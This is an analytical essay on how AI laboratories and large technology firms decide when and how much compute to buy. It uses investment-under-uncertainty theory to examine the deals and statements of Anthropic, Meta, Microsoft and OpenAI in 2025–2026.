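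The competition extends to the companies that supply hardware makers. Amazon bought a stake of about $48 million in the Taiwanese circuit-board maker Gold Circuit Electronics in September 2026, according to TechRadar. Most of Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments are for later years, including $203 billion for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. Makers of competing chips have to find other sources for the memory those commitments cover.

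Pre-emption of this kind can make L act like S. Suppose L needs more chips in 2028 to serve its customers and would normally order them in 2027. If buyers with short timelines reserve the 2028 supply in 2026, L has to order in 2026 too, even though its view of AGI hasn't changed. A few buyers who expect AGI soon, or who merely expect a shortage, can therefore make everyone order earlier.

The pressure eases when supply grows, and a company that locked in capacity at the peak may then pay more than its rivals, as early H100 renters did in 2024 and 2025. If L thinks the shortage will end in 2028, it only needs to reserve enough capacity to last until then.

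### Reaching AGI first

If the laboratory with more compute wins the race to AGI, S has a much stronger reason than L to buy early. Suppose two laboratories have equal budgets, each makes a single purchase and receives its chips immediately, and the winner is whichever has done more computation by the expected date of AGI. In a two-year race, a laboratory that buys today does two years' worth of computing on today's chips. A rival that waits a year gets 49% more performance for the same money but has only one year to use it, so it does about 1.5 years' worth and loses. In a ten-year race, the laboratory that buys today does at most ten years' worth. A rival that waits three and a half years gets four times the performance, does about 26 years' worth in the time left, and wins.

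In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues reached the related conclusion that, under some conditions, a firm with a tiny head start in research can discourage its rivals from competing at all. This depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. In the ten-year race, better hardware lets the late buyer leapfrog. Real laboratories buy chips every year, so L can compete now and still buy better chips later.

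Racing also matters less if extra compute brings only small gains. Amodei told Patel that returns are logarithmic, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute used. In his example, a company that raises the share of compute it spends on training from 50% to 70% gets 1.4 times as much training compute and a slightly better model. If compute triples every year, a rival closes a 1.4-fold lead in under four months. Patel objected that a company can't ignore a competitor that buys far more.

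The value of four months depends on what the winner gets. Amodei expects AI to end up with three or four large companies, as cloud computing did, because entry is very expensive and models differ in what they do well. If so, a laboratory that reaches AGI a few months late still has a good business, and neither S nor L should pay much to be first. However, Amodei runs one of the companies likely to survive, and has obvious reasons not to predict a monopoly.

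The main counterargument is that AGI could do AI research. Patel pointed out that a laboratory with a "country of geniuses" could put them to work on better AI, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. In that case, being first could be worth almost any price, and waiting for cheaper chips would be a mistake for anyone close to AGI. Amodei considered the possibility that AI systems able to build AI would spread through the economy and leave no company with an advantage. No precedent settles which is right. The answer affects how early to buy as much as the date of AGI does, since S has little reason to hurry if being first brings no lasting advantage.

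### When a long wait favours ordering early

Uncertainty usually favours waiting, because the buyer may learn something that changes the decision. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed that long lead times can reverse this, so that more uncertainty makes a firm invest sooner.

Suppose a company will learn in one year whether demand will be high from year 2 onwards. If delivery takes a year or less, it can wait for the news before ordering and still have the hardware by year 2. If delivery takes 18 months, waiting means the hardware arrives in year 2.5, and the company misses half a year of high demand. Say that half year would be worth $10 million, the chance of high demand is 50%, and cancelling an order costs $2 million. Ordering now is then better than waiting by $4 million on average. If the future becomes more uncertain, so that the half year of high demand would be worth $20 million and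 low demand would be even worse than before, the advantage rises to $9 million, because the company can still cancel for $2 million if demand is low.

*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reworks Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. It finds that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lead time is short. When the lead time is long enough, rising uncertainty at first increases the profit a firm requires before it invests, then reduces it. The longer the lead time, the wider the range in which uncertainty speeds up investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that if the lead time is above a certain threshold and the firm doesn't discount the future, it invests at the same time and on the same scale as it would without uncertainty.

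These models weren't built for AI chips, so they don't establish whether 18 months is long enough. The effect also depends on the buyer being able to leave the contract at low cost. A laboratory with a 90-day exit can order early and cancel if AGI looks further away, but one with a five-year non-cancellable lease has to keep paying.

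## Buying when the arrival date is uncertain

A company with a non-cancellable lease has to keep paying even if AGI is further away than it expected. The simplest protection is to sign later, when more is known. But then the chips also arrive later, so the choice depends on whether signing too early or too late would do more harm.

### What a company gains by waiting

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated the value of keeping such a choice open. A company that can invest whenever it likes holds something similar to a stock option, and it gives up that option when it invests, so the investment must be worth at least its cost plus the value of the lost option. With plausible numbers, they found that a company should wait until a project is worth about twice what it costs.

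Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their standard example, the interest rate is 4%, the finished project would pay out 4% of its value each year, and that value fluctuates by about 20% a year. The company should invest once the project is worth twice its cost. If the value fluctuated by 40% a year, the company should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost.

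Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion under a contract that the buyer can't cancel. It will bring in $18 billion if demand for AI is strong and $4 billion if demand is weak. Each is equally likely, and the buyer will know which within a year. Signing today gains $1 billion on average. A buyer who waits to find out loses the first year's income, say $2 billion, but signs only if demand is strong. That buyer gains $6 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $3 billion on average, so waiting is better even though signing today is also profitable on average.

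If strong demand would bring in $28 billion instead of $18 billion, signing today and waiting both gain $5 billion more on average, so waiting is still ahead by $2 billion. But if weak demand would bring in $8 billion instead of $4 billion, the advantage of waiting disappears. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle" in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). Whether to invest now depends on how bad the bad outcome might be but not on how good the good outcome might be, because a company that waits can still take advantage of the good one.

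The principle assumes that the cost of delay stays the same. In the original example, if a year's delay cost more than $6 billion when demand was strong, the buyer should sign today. A long lead time, or a shortage that leaves latecomers with nothing to buy, can make delay that expensive.

Waiting is also worthless if the buyer would learn nothing in the meantime. S would learn more about AGI in a year than L would, because S would have to change its forecast if progress stalled, whereas L never expected AGI so soon. Both would learn how fast their customers' spending was growing.

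### The trillion-dollar order

Amodei made a version of the bad-news argument when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Since data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, he had to choose early in 2026 how much compute to have in 2027.

If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. Amodei said that if revenue were then only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or reaching $1 trillion one year late, would also bankrupt it.

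The $800 billion case is the least convincing of these. In it, the compute bill equals the whole forecast revenue, so even if everything had gone to plan, Anthropic would at best have broken even. Later in the interview, Amodei described a profitable AI company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and takes in $150 billion. At that ratio, a company forecasting $1 trillion of revenue would need about $670 billion of compute, which it could still pay for with $800 billion of revenue.

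The other two cases are much stronger, because revenue would be far below $670 billion in both. Fivefold growth would give $250 billion at the end of 2027, and a one-year delay would leave revenue at $100 billion.

Amodei chose to commit hundreds of billions of dollars instead of trillions. He said Anthropic had bought enough to do well if demand was strong, but not enough for another full tenfold increase. He thought the company could take somewhat more risk than others because it sells mostly to businesses, whose demand is steadier than consumers', and because its margins leave room for error. He suspected that some competitors hadn't worked through the numbers.

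### When AGI arrives and when it pays

Amodei treated when the technology would arrive and when the revenue would follow as separate questions. He was highly confident that his "country of geniuses" would exist within a few years, and had a hunch that it would take only one or two. He was less sure how long it would then take to earn trillions of dollars. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

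His evidence for a lag came partly from Anthropic's own customers. Large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months after individual programmers and start-ups, because the large companies' lawyers had to approve it and somebody had to set it up for everyone. He also said that even if an AI could discover a cure for every disease, somebody would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. The COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

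Patel thought people used slow adoption as an excuse for what AI couldn't yet do. Employers already go through the trouble of hiring people, and an AI worker should be easier to take on. It can read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer that has checked one copy can hire as many more as it likes.

If the technology comes one to three years after February 2026 and trillions of dollars in revenue follow one to five years later, as in Amodei's two ranges, that revenue could arrive at any time from early 2028 to early 2034. A five-year contract starting at the end of 2027 would end in late 2032, more than a year before the latest date in that range. But Amodei found it hard to believe that the industry wouldn't be earning trillions before 2030. In his slow scenario, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and it takes two more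 years to reach the trillions.

S could therefore be certain that AGI will arrive in late 2028 and still not know whether AGI will earn enough to pay for a data centre in 2029 or in 2033. Because of lead times, S would have to order the data centre before finding out.

### Patel's objections

Dwarkesh Patel agreed that it was sensible not to buy trillions of dollars of compute, but objected that this didn't match Amodei's forecast. Somebody who thought the world was ten years away from earning trillions from AI could have made the same purchases. In his March interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis and isn't related to him, he complained that people thought he was urging Amodei to gamble, when his point was that Amodei's statements were inconsistent.

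Patel also thought that AI as good as the "country of geniuses" Amodei described could create its own demand. If banks and drug companies were slow to adopt it, the AI could start its own companies. If clinical trials delayed those companies for a year, an AI laboratory could use it to develop better AI in the meantime. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses.

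Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

He gave a similar answer when Patel asked why a laboratory shouldn't spend far more than half of its compute on research. Returns are logarithmic, so a company that already spends $50 billion a year on training gets little from another $20 billion. It might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers. Patel replied that even the diminished returns on a genius could be quite high.

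Patel's last objection was that Anthropic seemed to be buying too little compute even for Amodei's slowest timeline. He argued that if AGI was at most three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered that the industry was on course to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Patel pointed out that this was the total for all companies, and estimated that if Anthropic tripled its compute each year, it might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. Amodei said those numbers were too small but wouldn't give his own.

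Patel's estimate has held up fairly well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports, citing two people who know the company's plans, that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If it doubled again in 2028, it would pass 10 gigawatts during that year.

### How much to order

A simple rule helps to judge whether Amodei's purchases fit his forecasts. It comes from the newsvendor problem in operations research, in which a newspaper seller has to order copies in the morning without knowing how many people will buy one.

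Suppose a unit of compute costs c whether or not anyone uses it. It earns v if demand is high and nothing if demand is low. If p is the probability of high demand, buying the unit gains v − c with probability p and loses c otherwise. The company should order enough for high demand if:

p > c / v

In Amodei's simplified example, $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. That makes c equal to 1 and v equal to 3, so a one-third chance of high demand is enough to justify buying the compute. This supports Patel, because a company should then prepare for a boom even if it thinks the boom probably won't happen.

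But the rule treats a loss as merely the money spent on the unused compute. If ordering too much would bankrupt the company, it also loses its future business. Let b be that extra loss per unit when demand is low. The rule becomes:

p > (c + b) / (v + b)

If b is 2, or twice what the compute cost, the company should prepare for high demand only if its probability is above 60%.

Suppose S thinks there is a 55% chance that AGI will bring in high revenue in time to pay for a contract, and L thinks there is a 10% chance. If there were no risk of bankruptcy, S should sign and L shouldn't. If b is 2, neither should sign. An outsider who inferred from S's caution that S had long timelines, as Patel did with Amodei, would be wrong.

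The rule also helps a company decide how much to order, because each extra unit earns money only if demand is high enough to need it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 25% chance of $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2027, a 30% chance of $250 billion and a 45% chance of $100 billion. The chance of at least $250 billion is then 55%. With a threshold of one third, the company should order enough for $250 billion, which takes about $83 billion a year of compute for customers. With a threshold of 60%, it should order enough for only $100 billion, which takes about $33 billion a year. It should not order enough for $1 trillion in either case, because the 25% chance of that revenue is below both thresholds.

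The replies that Patel and Amodei gave each other change different parts of the rule:

- If a rival would take customers from a company that ordered too little, that loss adds to the value of each unit when demand is high. A loss of 2 per unit lowers the threshold from 60% to 43%.
- If the company could use idle compute for something worth half of what it cost, such as research, the threshold falls to 56%. However, research may not produce cash in time to pay the bill.
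- If returns diminish, so that an extra unit earns 2 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 75%.
- If every dollar of compute for customers requires another dollar for training, the threshold is 67% even without the risk of bankruptcy, and 80% with it.

Reselling unwanted compute could also make bankruptcy less likely, but whether it does depends on what went wrong. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more chips and might take over the contracts. If AI revenue came late for everyone, all the labs would be trying to shed capacity at the same time.

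Nobody outside Anthropic knows what value of b Amodei has in mind, and a high enough value could justify almost any amount of caution. But b should vary between orders. A company with a lot of cash can survive a few mistakes, so the first extra data centre adds little risk of bankruptcy, though the tenth might add a lot. If fear of bankruptcy held Anthropic back, it should have bought more as it became richer, even if its AGI forecast didn't change.

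### Growth beyond the plan

Demand soon exceeded what Anthropic had prepared for. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview published in June, Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold yearly growth but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. At that pace it would have grown about 80-fold in a year. He said planning for that would have been irrational, because a company that did so and grew only tenfold would have eight times as much compute as it needed.

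In February he told Patel that Anthropic's purchases wouldn't cover a full tenfold increase, which doesn't quite match his account in June. He may have meant different things by "growth", since he spoke of compute in one sentence and revenue in the next.

Revenue and compute spending don't have to rise together. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its spending on compute was only 3.8 times as high. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the order-size rule without bankruptcy, this increase lowers the threshold from 250%, which no probability can reach, to 48%. In early 2025, Anthropic could justify its compute only by expected future revenue, but a year later its current customers could pay for much of it.

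Growth then slowed. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about two and a half times the first quarter's, and grew by about 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. One more quarter of 45% growth would raise that rate to about $97 billion, which would almost exactly match the tenfold increase that Amodei had described in February.

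On this evidence, Amodei was also right to reject the trillion-dollar order. If Anthropic kept growing 45% a quarter, or about 4.4-fold a year, until the end of 2027, it would be taking in about $430 billion a year, less than half of what it would have owed. But he could still have ordered too little for 2026, even if he was right about 2027.

### What Anthropic bought, and when

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic executives realised in late 2025 that they were running out of compute. At a conference that December, Amodei said that the "cone of uncertainty" about how much the company would need was so wide that it was hard not to make a mistake. Anthropic limited free use of its products, raised some prices and began signing contracts with dozens of suppliers.

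In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres. In April 2026 it finalised a ten-year agreement with Amazon; the terms are in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In May it made a deal with SpaceX for the entire capacity of a data centre in Memphis. sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week* reports that this capacity was due to come online within the month, and that Anthropic signed a smaller deal with the network company Akamai the same week.

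By August, Anthropic was buying from much less established suppliers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a contract with Volta, and *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) covers another with Nscale, a data-centre start-up. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* dates the unconfirmed deal for gas-fired generators to late September.

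| Date | Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere | $50 billion | Ma |
| April 2026 | Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Hindustan Times |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | Over 220,000 GPUs, more than 300 megawatts | sensemaker |
| May 2026 | Akamai | $1.8 billion | sensemaker |
| August 2026 | Volta | $10 billion over six years | Stanciuc |
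| August 2026 | Nscale | $45 billion over six years, 460 megawatts | Kobie |
| September 2026 | OnePWR | $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of generators | CNA |

The Indian Express reports further commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and $41.3 billion to Lambda, which rents out GPUs. Anthropic also began considering smaller data centres than it had wanted, first at 200 megawatts and later as small as 50. When one of its suppliers had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium near Buffalo, Anthropic and the supplier brought in workers from other areas at higher cost.

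The Nscale contract works out to about $16 million a year per megawatt. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel put the usual cost at $10 million to $15 million and said it was starting to rise. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in what they include.

The SpaceX agreements grew over the summer, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December. That is $37 billion a year, more than half of its annualised third-quarter revenue. A fixed contract of that size would be very dangerous, but the 90-day exit lets Anthropic get the chips now and still respond to bad news. But SpaceX has the same right, and would be most likely to use it when other buyers were offering more, which is when Anthropic would need the chips most.

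### How much risk Anthropic took on

By November, Anthropic had committed to spend far more than it had planned a year earlier. The $900.9 billion total is still less than a fifth of the $5 trillion that Amodei had refused to spend, and is spread over a much longer time. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due through 2030, which averages roughly $105 billion a year. Another $150 billion to $175 billion comes without fixed dollar commitments.

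Anthropic needs revenue to rise by almost 60% from its third-quarter level to cover payments of $105 billion a year, and by more to pay its staff and sales partners too. That is much more likely than another tenfold increase. The company also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, enough for about 15 months of payments at that average rate.

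Investors supplied most of that money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that leading laboratories would probably hit some other limit on adding compute before they ran short of financing. The new money lowered b in the order-size rule, so buying more was reasonable even if Amodei's view of AGI hadn't changed.

But the danger he described remains. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill regardless (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering large customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend for several years, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

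### Whether it had bought too little

Dylan Patel said in March that Anthropic had blundered by being so cautious in buying compute, while OpenAI had signed every large deal it could. He said Anthropic would have to use lower-quality providers that it would once have avoided, and pay more, either by bidding for chips at the last minute or by sharing revenue with cloud companies that run Claude on their own machines. He knew of AI labs paying as much as $2.40 an hour for each H100 on two- to three-year contracts. He estimated that providing one cost $1.40 an hour.

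OpenAI was making the same argument to investors at the time, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI is a rival making a sales pitch, but an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* also thought compute could hold Anthropic back. When Anthropic runs short of compute, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity.

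But OpenAI's approach had nearly gone wrong. Dylan Patel recalled that suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because they didn't believe it could pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building data centres for OpenAI, fell sharply. Suppliers changed their minds after OpenAI raised $110 billion. If investors had put in less money, Amodei's caution might have looked wise.

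In June, Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard". He said the market was liquid, and that a company which could use compute well might have to wait only a month or two for it. The Memphis deal is consistent with this, as is Epoch AI's estimate that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty for them to bid for.

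Anthropic caught up quickly. Dylan Patel estimated in August that it had started 2026 with less than 2 gigawatts and would end it with more than 5, about the same as OpenAI. His year-end estimate is well above the 3.5 gigawatts that The Indian Express reported, perhaps partly because he counts machines that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers.

By Amodei's reasoning, though, Anthropic had underestimated demand. He had told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI company has to buy its compute in advance, so it profits when it gets more customers than it planned for and loses money when it gets fewer. Anthropic made an operating profit of just under $1 billion in the second quarter, after losing $1.7 billion in the first.

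Amodei had also predicted that unexpected demand would squeeze research. That didn't happen in the first half of 2026, when serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending. Moving a tenth of its total compute from research to serving would have let the company serve at least a third more customers, so part of the shortage was a choice. If Anthropic turned away paying customers to protect its research, it presumably values that research highly, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument that extra research compute brings little benefit. However, research and serving may need different machines, so moving compute between them may not be that easy.

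The slowdown in the third quarter makes it harder to say how much revenue Anthropic lost for lack of compute. Hindustan Times attributes the slowdown partly to problems that more chips wouldn't have solved, including customers limiting their spending or building alternatives, and competition from OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

The order-size rule can include late purchases too. Suppose a company that waits can still buy compute after demand turns out to be high, at a price of c′ per unit. Ordering early then saves it c′ when demand is high, instead of earning it v, so it should order early only if:

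p > c / c′

If buying late costs 50% more, the company should order early only if high demand is at least 67% likely. If low demand would also cause a bankruptcy loss of twice the early price, that threshold rises to 86%. Under both short and long timelines, waiting and paying the higher price would usually make sense, as long as the delay was short.

That may not last. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40% to 50% of all new AI compute in 2027. He thinks that to take 70% to 80% in 2028, they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt, since less advanced competitors can already make money at today's prices. If the late price were double the early one, the threshold would fall from 67% to 50%, or from 86% to 75% when the risk of bankruptcy is included. If no capacity were left at a price the company could afford, the threshold would return to one third,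 or 60% with the bankruptcy risk.

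## What the large buyers did and said

While Anthropic was holding back in 2025, Meta was arguing for buying more compute than it needed. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. Its capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported in October that it planned to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

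Spending in the rest of the industry was growing at about the same rate. Melissa Otto of S&P Global estimates that capex on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). These totals include both chips that newer ones may soon outclass and buildings that last for decades. The buyers gave quite different reasons for the spending.

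### Meta's three outcomes

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that because new infrastructure takes so long to build, he would rather risk having capacity before Meta needed it than too late. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he said that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was possible in three years but Meta had planned its building for five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he considered the most important technology. He accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars by building early.

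Mark Zuckerberg gave the full argument on an earnings call in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). He said some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five years, seven years or longer, but he didn't say which of them he agreed with. He planned to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases.

Mark Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence came soon, Meta would have the compute to take advantage of it. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra compute to choose better posts and advertisements for its users, work that he said was profitable and short of compute. If Meta had too much compute even for that, it would slow new building until it needed all the compute it had. He also mentioned selling the surplus. Outsiders asked almost every week to use Meta's models or spare compute, but Meta hadn't yet sold them any.

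Zuckerberg said that in the very worst case, Meta would have "prebuilt for a couple of years", with some loss and depreciation. The size of that loss would depend on what Meta had built. Suppose $10 billion of chips sat idle for two years. As in the earlier example of two laboratories, waiting would have cut their cost to $3.7 billion in today's money, so Meta would have wasted $6.3 billion. If it had spent the $10 billion on buildings and power equipment whose price didn't change, it would have wasted only about $1.7 billion, at the same 10% interest rate.

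The chips would be completely idle only if the second outcome failed too, and most of the argument depends on that outcome. Meta's evidence for it was a series of small improvements to a very large business. In one test, an ad-ranking model that used more compute raised conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an advertisement) on Instagram by more than 2%. A 2% gain across all of Meta's advertising, then about $200 billion a year, would bring in $4 billion a year. At the 55% user cost worked out earlier for an H100, that would justify about $7 billion of chips, before counting power and buildings. Meta would need many such gains to justify what it planned to buy in 2026.

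Zuckerberg also said that Meta repeatedly built enough compute to meet a forecast it considered aggressive, then found that it wanted more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because teams usually ask for more of something they don't pay for.

Zuckerberg said on the call that he wanted to be sure Meta was "not underinvesting", and Meta's shares fell sharply afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

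### Chips for 2027, land and power for 2028

In April, Meta raised its 2026 capex plan from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Belcourt, an automated summary of company results, reports that Meta attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and partly to data-centre costs. If so, much of the increase buys no additional computing. Belcourt also reports that Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion that quarter through cloud contracts and infrastructure agreements. These commitments are firmer than a capex plan, which Meta can change from one quarter to the next.

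On the July call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company wanted to maximise its capacity in 2026 and 2027 (Meta, 2026). For 2028, it was securing land and power but leaving decisions about chips and other expensive items until later. She said this was because Meta was short of compute and already had profitable uses for more, while its own needs and the industry's supply would both have changed a lot by 2028. She thought near-term capacity was more valuable, and declined to give a capex figure for 2027.

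Li had described the beginnings of this policy in October 2025, when she said that Meta was preparing sites so that it could add capacity quickly in later years. In its front-loading, Meta bought chips only for needs it could already see, and for later years, when superintelligence might or might not have arrived, it bought assets that keep their value.

On the July call, Zuckerberg also said that other companies were offering to buy Meta's compute at a significant premium over what Meta had paid. Such offers are better evidence of whether Meta had overbuilt than internal requests for compute, because an outside buyer has to pay, although Zuckerberg named no buyer and no price. When an analyst asked why Meta was then still renting capacity from others, he answered that there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand, and that he expected to earn a higher margin by selling AI services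 than by selling the underlying compute.

In October 2026 the shortage was holding back Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Muse had attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in six weeks. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that Meta hadn't launched it worldwide, partly because it needs so much computing. Li expected the total cost of serving users to rise even though Meta aimed to make its computing more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg hoped Muse would be highly profitable within a few years.

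Muse's costs would rise despite a tenfold improvement only if people used it more than ten times as much. This is plausible, because ten times its first 10 million users would be only about 3% of the 3.64 billion people who use one of Meta's apps each day.

By then the spending had used up Meta's spare cash flow. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $32.8 billion and its capex was $34.9 billion, a shortfall of $2.1 billion. A year earlier it had $10.6 billion left over. Its debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, though its cash also doubled, and it created a new class of shares that it can sell to raise money. Meta has to spend about $49 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its 2026 capex range, and about $59 billion to reach the top.

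### Microsoft's worry about a single generation

Microsoft slowed its data-centre expansion while Meta was speeding up. In February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States. A month later the bank said Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it expected to need, and said that Google and Meta had taken over some of what it gave up. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some places but still planned to spend more than $80 billion in the year to June 2025.

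Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the slowdown in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel. He said he hadn't wanted to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. Each generation also needs different cooling and a different amount of power per rack, so a building designed for one may be a poor fit for the next. And he didn't want Microsoft's cloud to become a host for a single enormous customer, which at the time meant OpenAI.

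Spreading purchases over several years can give a buyer more computing capacity for the same money. Suppose one buyer spends $40 billion on chips today, and another spends $10 billion at the start of each of four years. Assume that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, that chips arrive immediately and don't wear out, and that there is no interest. At the start of the fourth year, after the last purchase, the second buyer has twice as much computing capacity as the first. By the end of that year, both have done almost the same total amount of computing, and the second buyer's chips are newer on average.

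Spreading the purchases is clearly the better plan for buyer L. But S expects AGI after two years, and by then the buyer who spread the purchases has done less than half as much computing as the one who bought everything at the start. Nadella's policy therefore harms a company with short timelines much more than one with long timelines, unless the company has more money to spend each year anyway, as Microsoft does.

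The argument also fits chips much better than it fits buildings and power, which are what Microsoft actually gave up. In another podcast that autumn, Nadella said that his biggest problem was now a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, rather than a shortage of chips. He said he might end up with chips in storage that he couldn't plug in. It costs least to do the reverse, securing the site early and choosing the chips last. His point about cooling partly explains Microsoft's choice, but a company can at least alter a building that has the wrong cooling.

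Microsoft was short of capacity by late October 2025, when Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that she expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in that financial year and to roughly double the size of its data centres over two years. About half of the $34.9 billion it spent in the quarter to September went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

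Microsoft also rented from smaller companies that already had sites. It signed contracts of about five years with Nebius in September 2025, for $17.4 billion, and with IREN, a former bitcoin miner, in November, for $9.7 billion. These firm orders brought back some of the risk that Nadella had wanted to avoid, because IREN's contract is for GB300s and Microsoft will still be paying for them when several newer generations are on sale.

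### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI made the largest commitments of any buyer, and they are the hardest to total. In a broadcast in late October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion. He wrote the following week that they were spread over eight years, and that he expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025. The commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue.

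OpenAI had signed ordinary contracts for only some of the $1.4 trillion. It had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon over seven years, and the companies announced both deals themselves. The Wall Street Journal also reported a contract with Oracle for about $300 billion over roughly five years, citing unnamed sources for the figure.

The chip deals were less firm than the cloud contracts. Nvidia's plan to supply at least 10 gigawatts of systems began as a letter of intent, and Broadcom's 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators as a term sheet. AMD signed an agreement for 6 gigawatts but scheduled only the first gigawatt, which was due in the second half of 2026. Adding these deals to the cloud contracts could count the same gigawatt twice, because chips from Nvidia or AMD may end up in a data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI.

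In February 2026 CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. Later press reports put the figure at $750 billion and then at $856 billion. These are spending forecasts, which include both contracts OpenAI can't get out of and capacity it may still decide not to buy.

At first sight, OpenAI cut its plans by more than half between November and February and then restored some of the cut. But the periods differ. If each total is spread evenly, with the later ones covering 2026 to 2030, the yearly averages are much closer together:

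| Total | Period | Average per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion | Altman's own statement |
| $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion | CNBC, unnamed source |
| $750 billion | To 2030 | $150 billion | Press reports |
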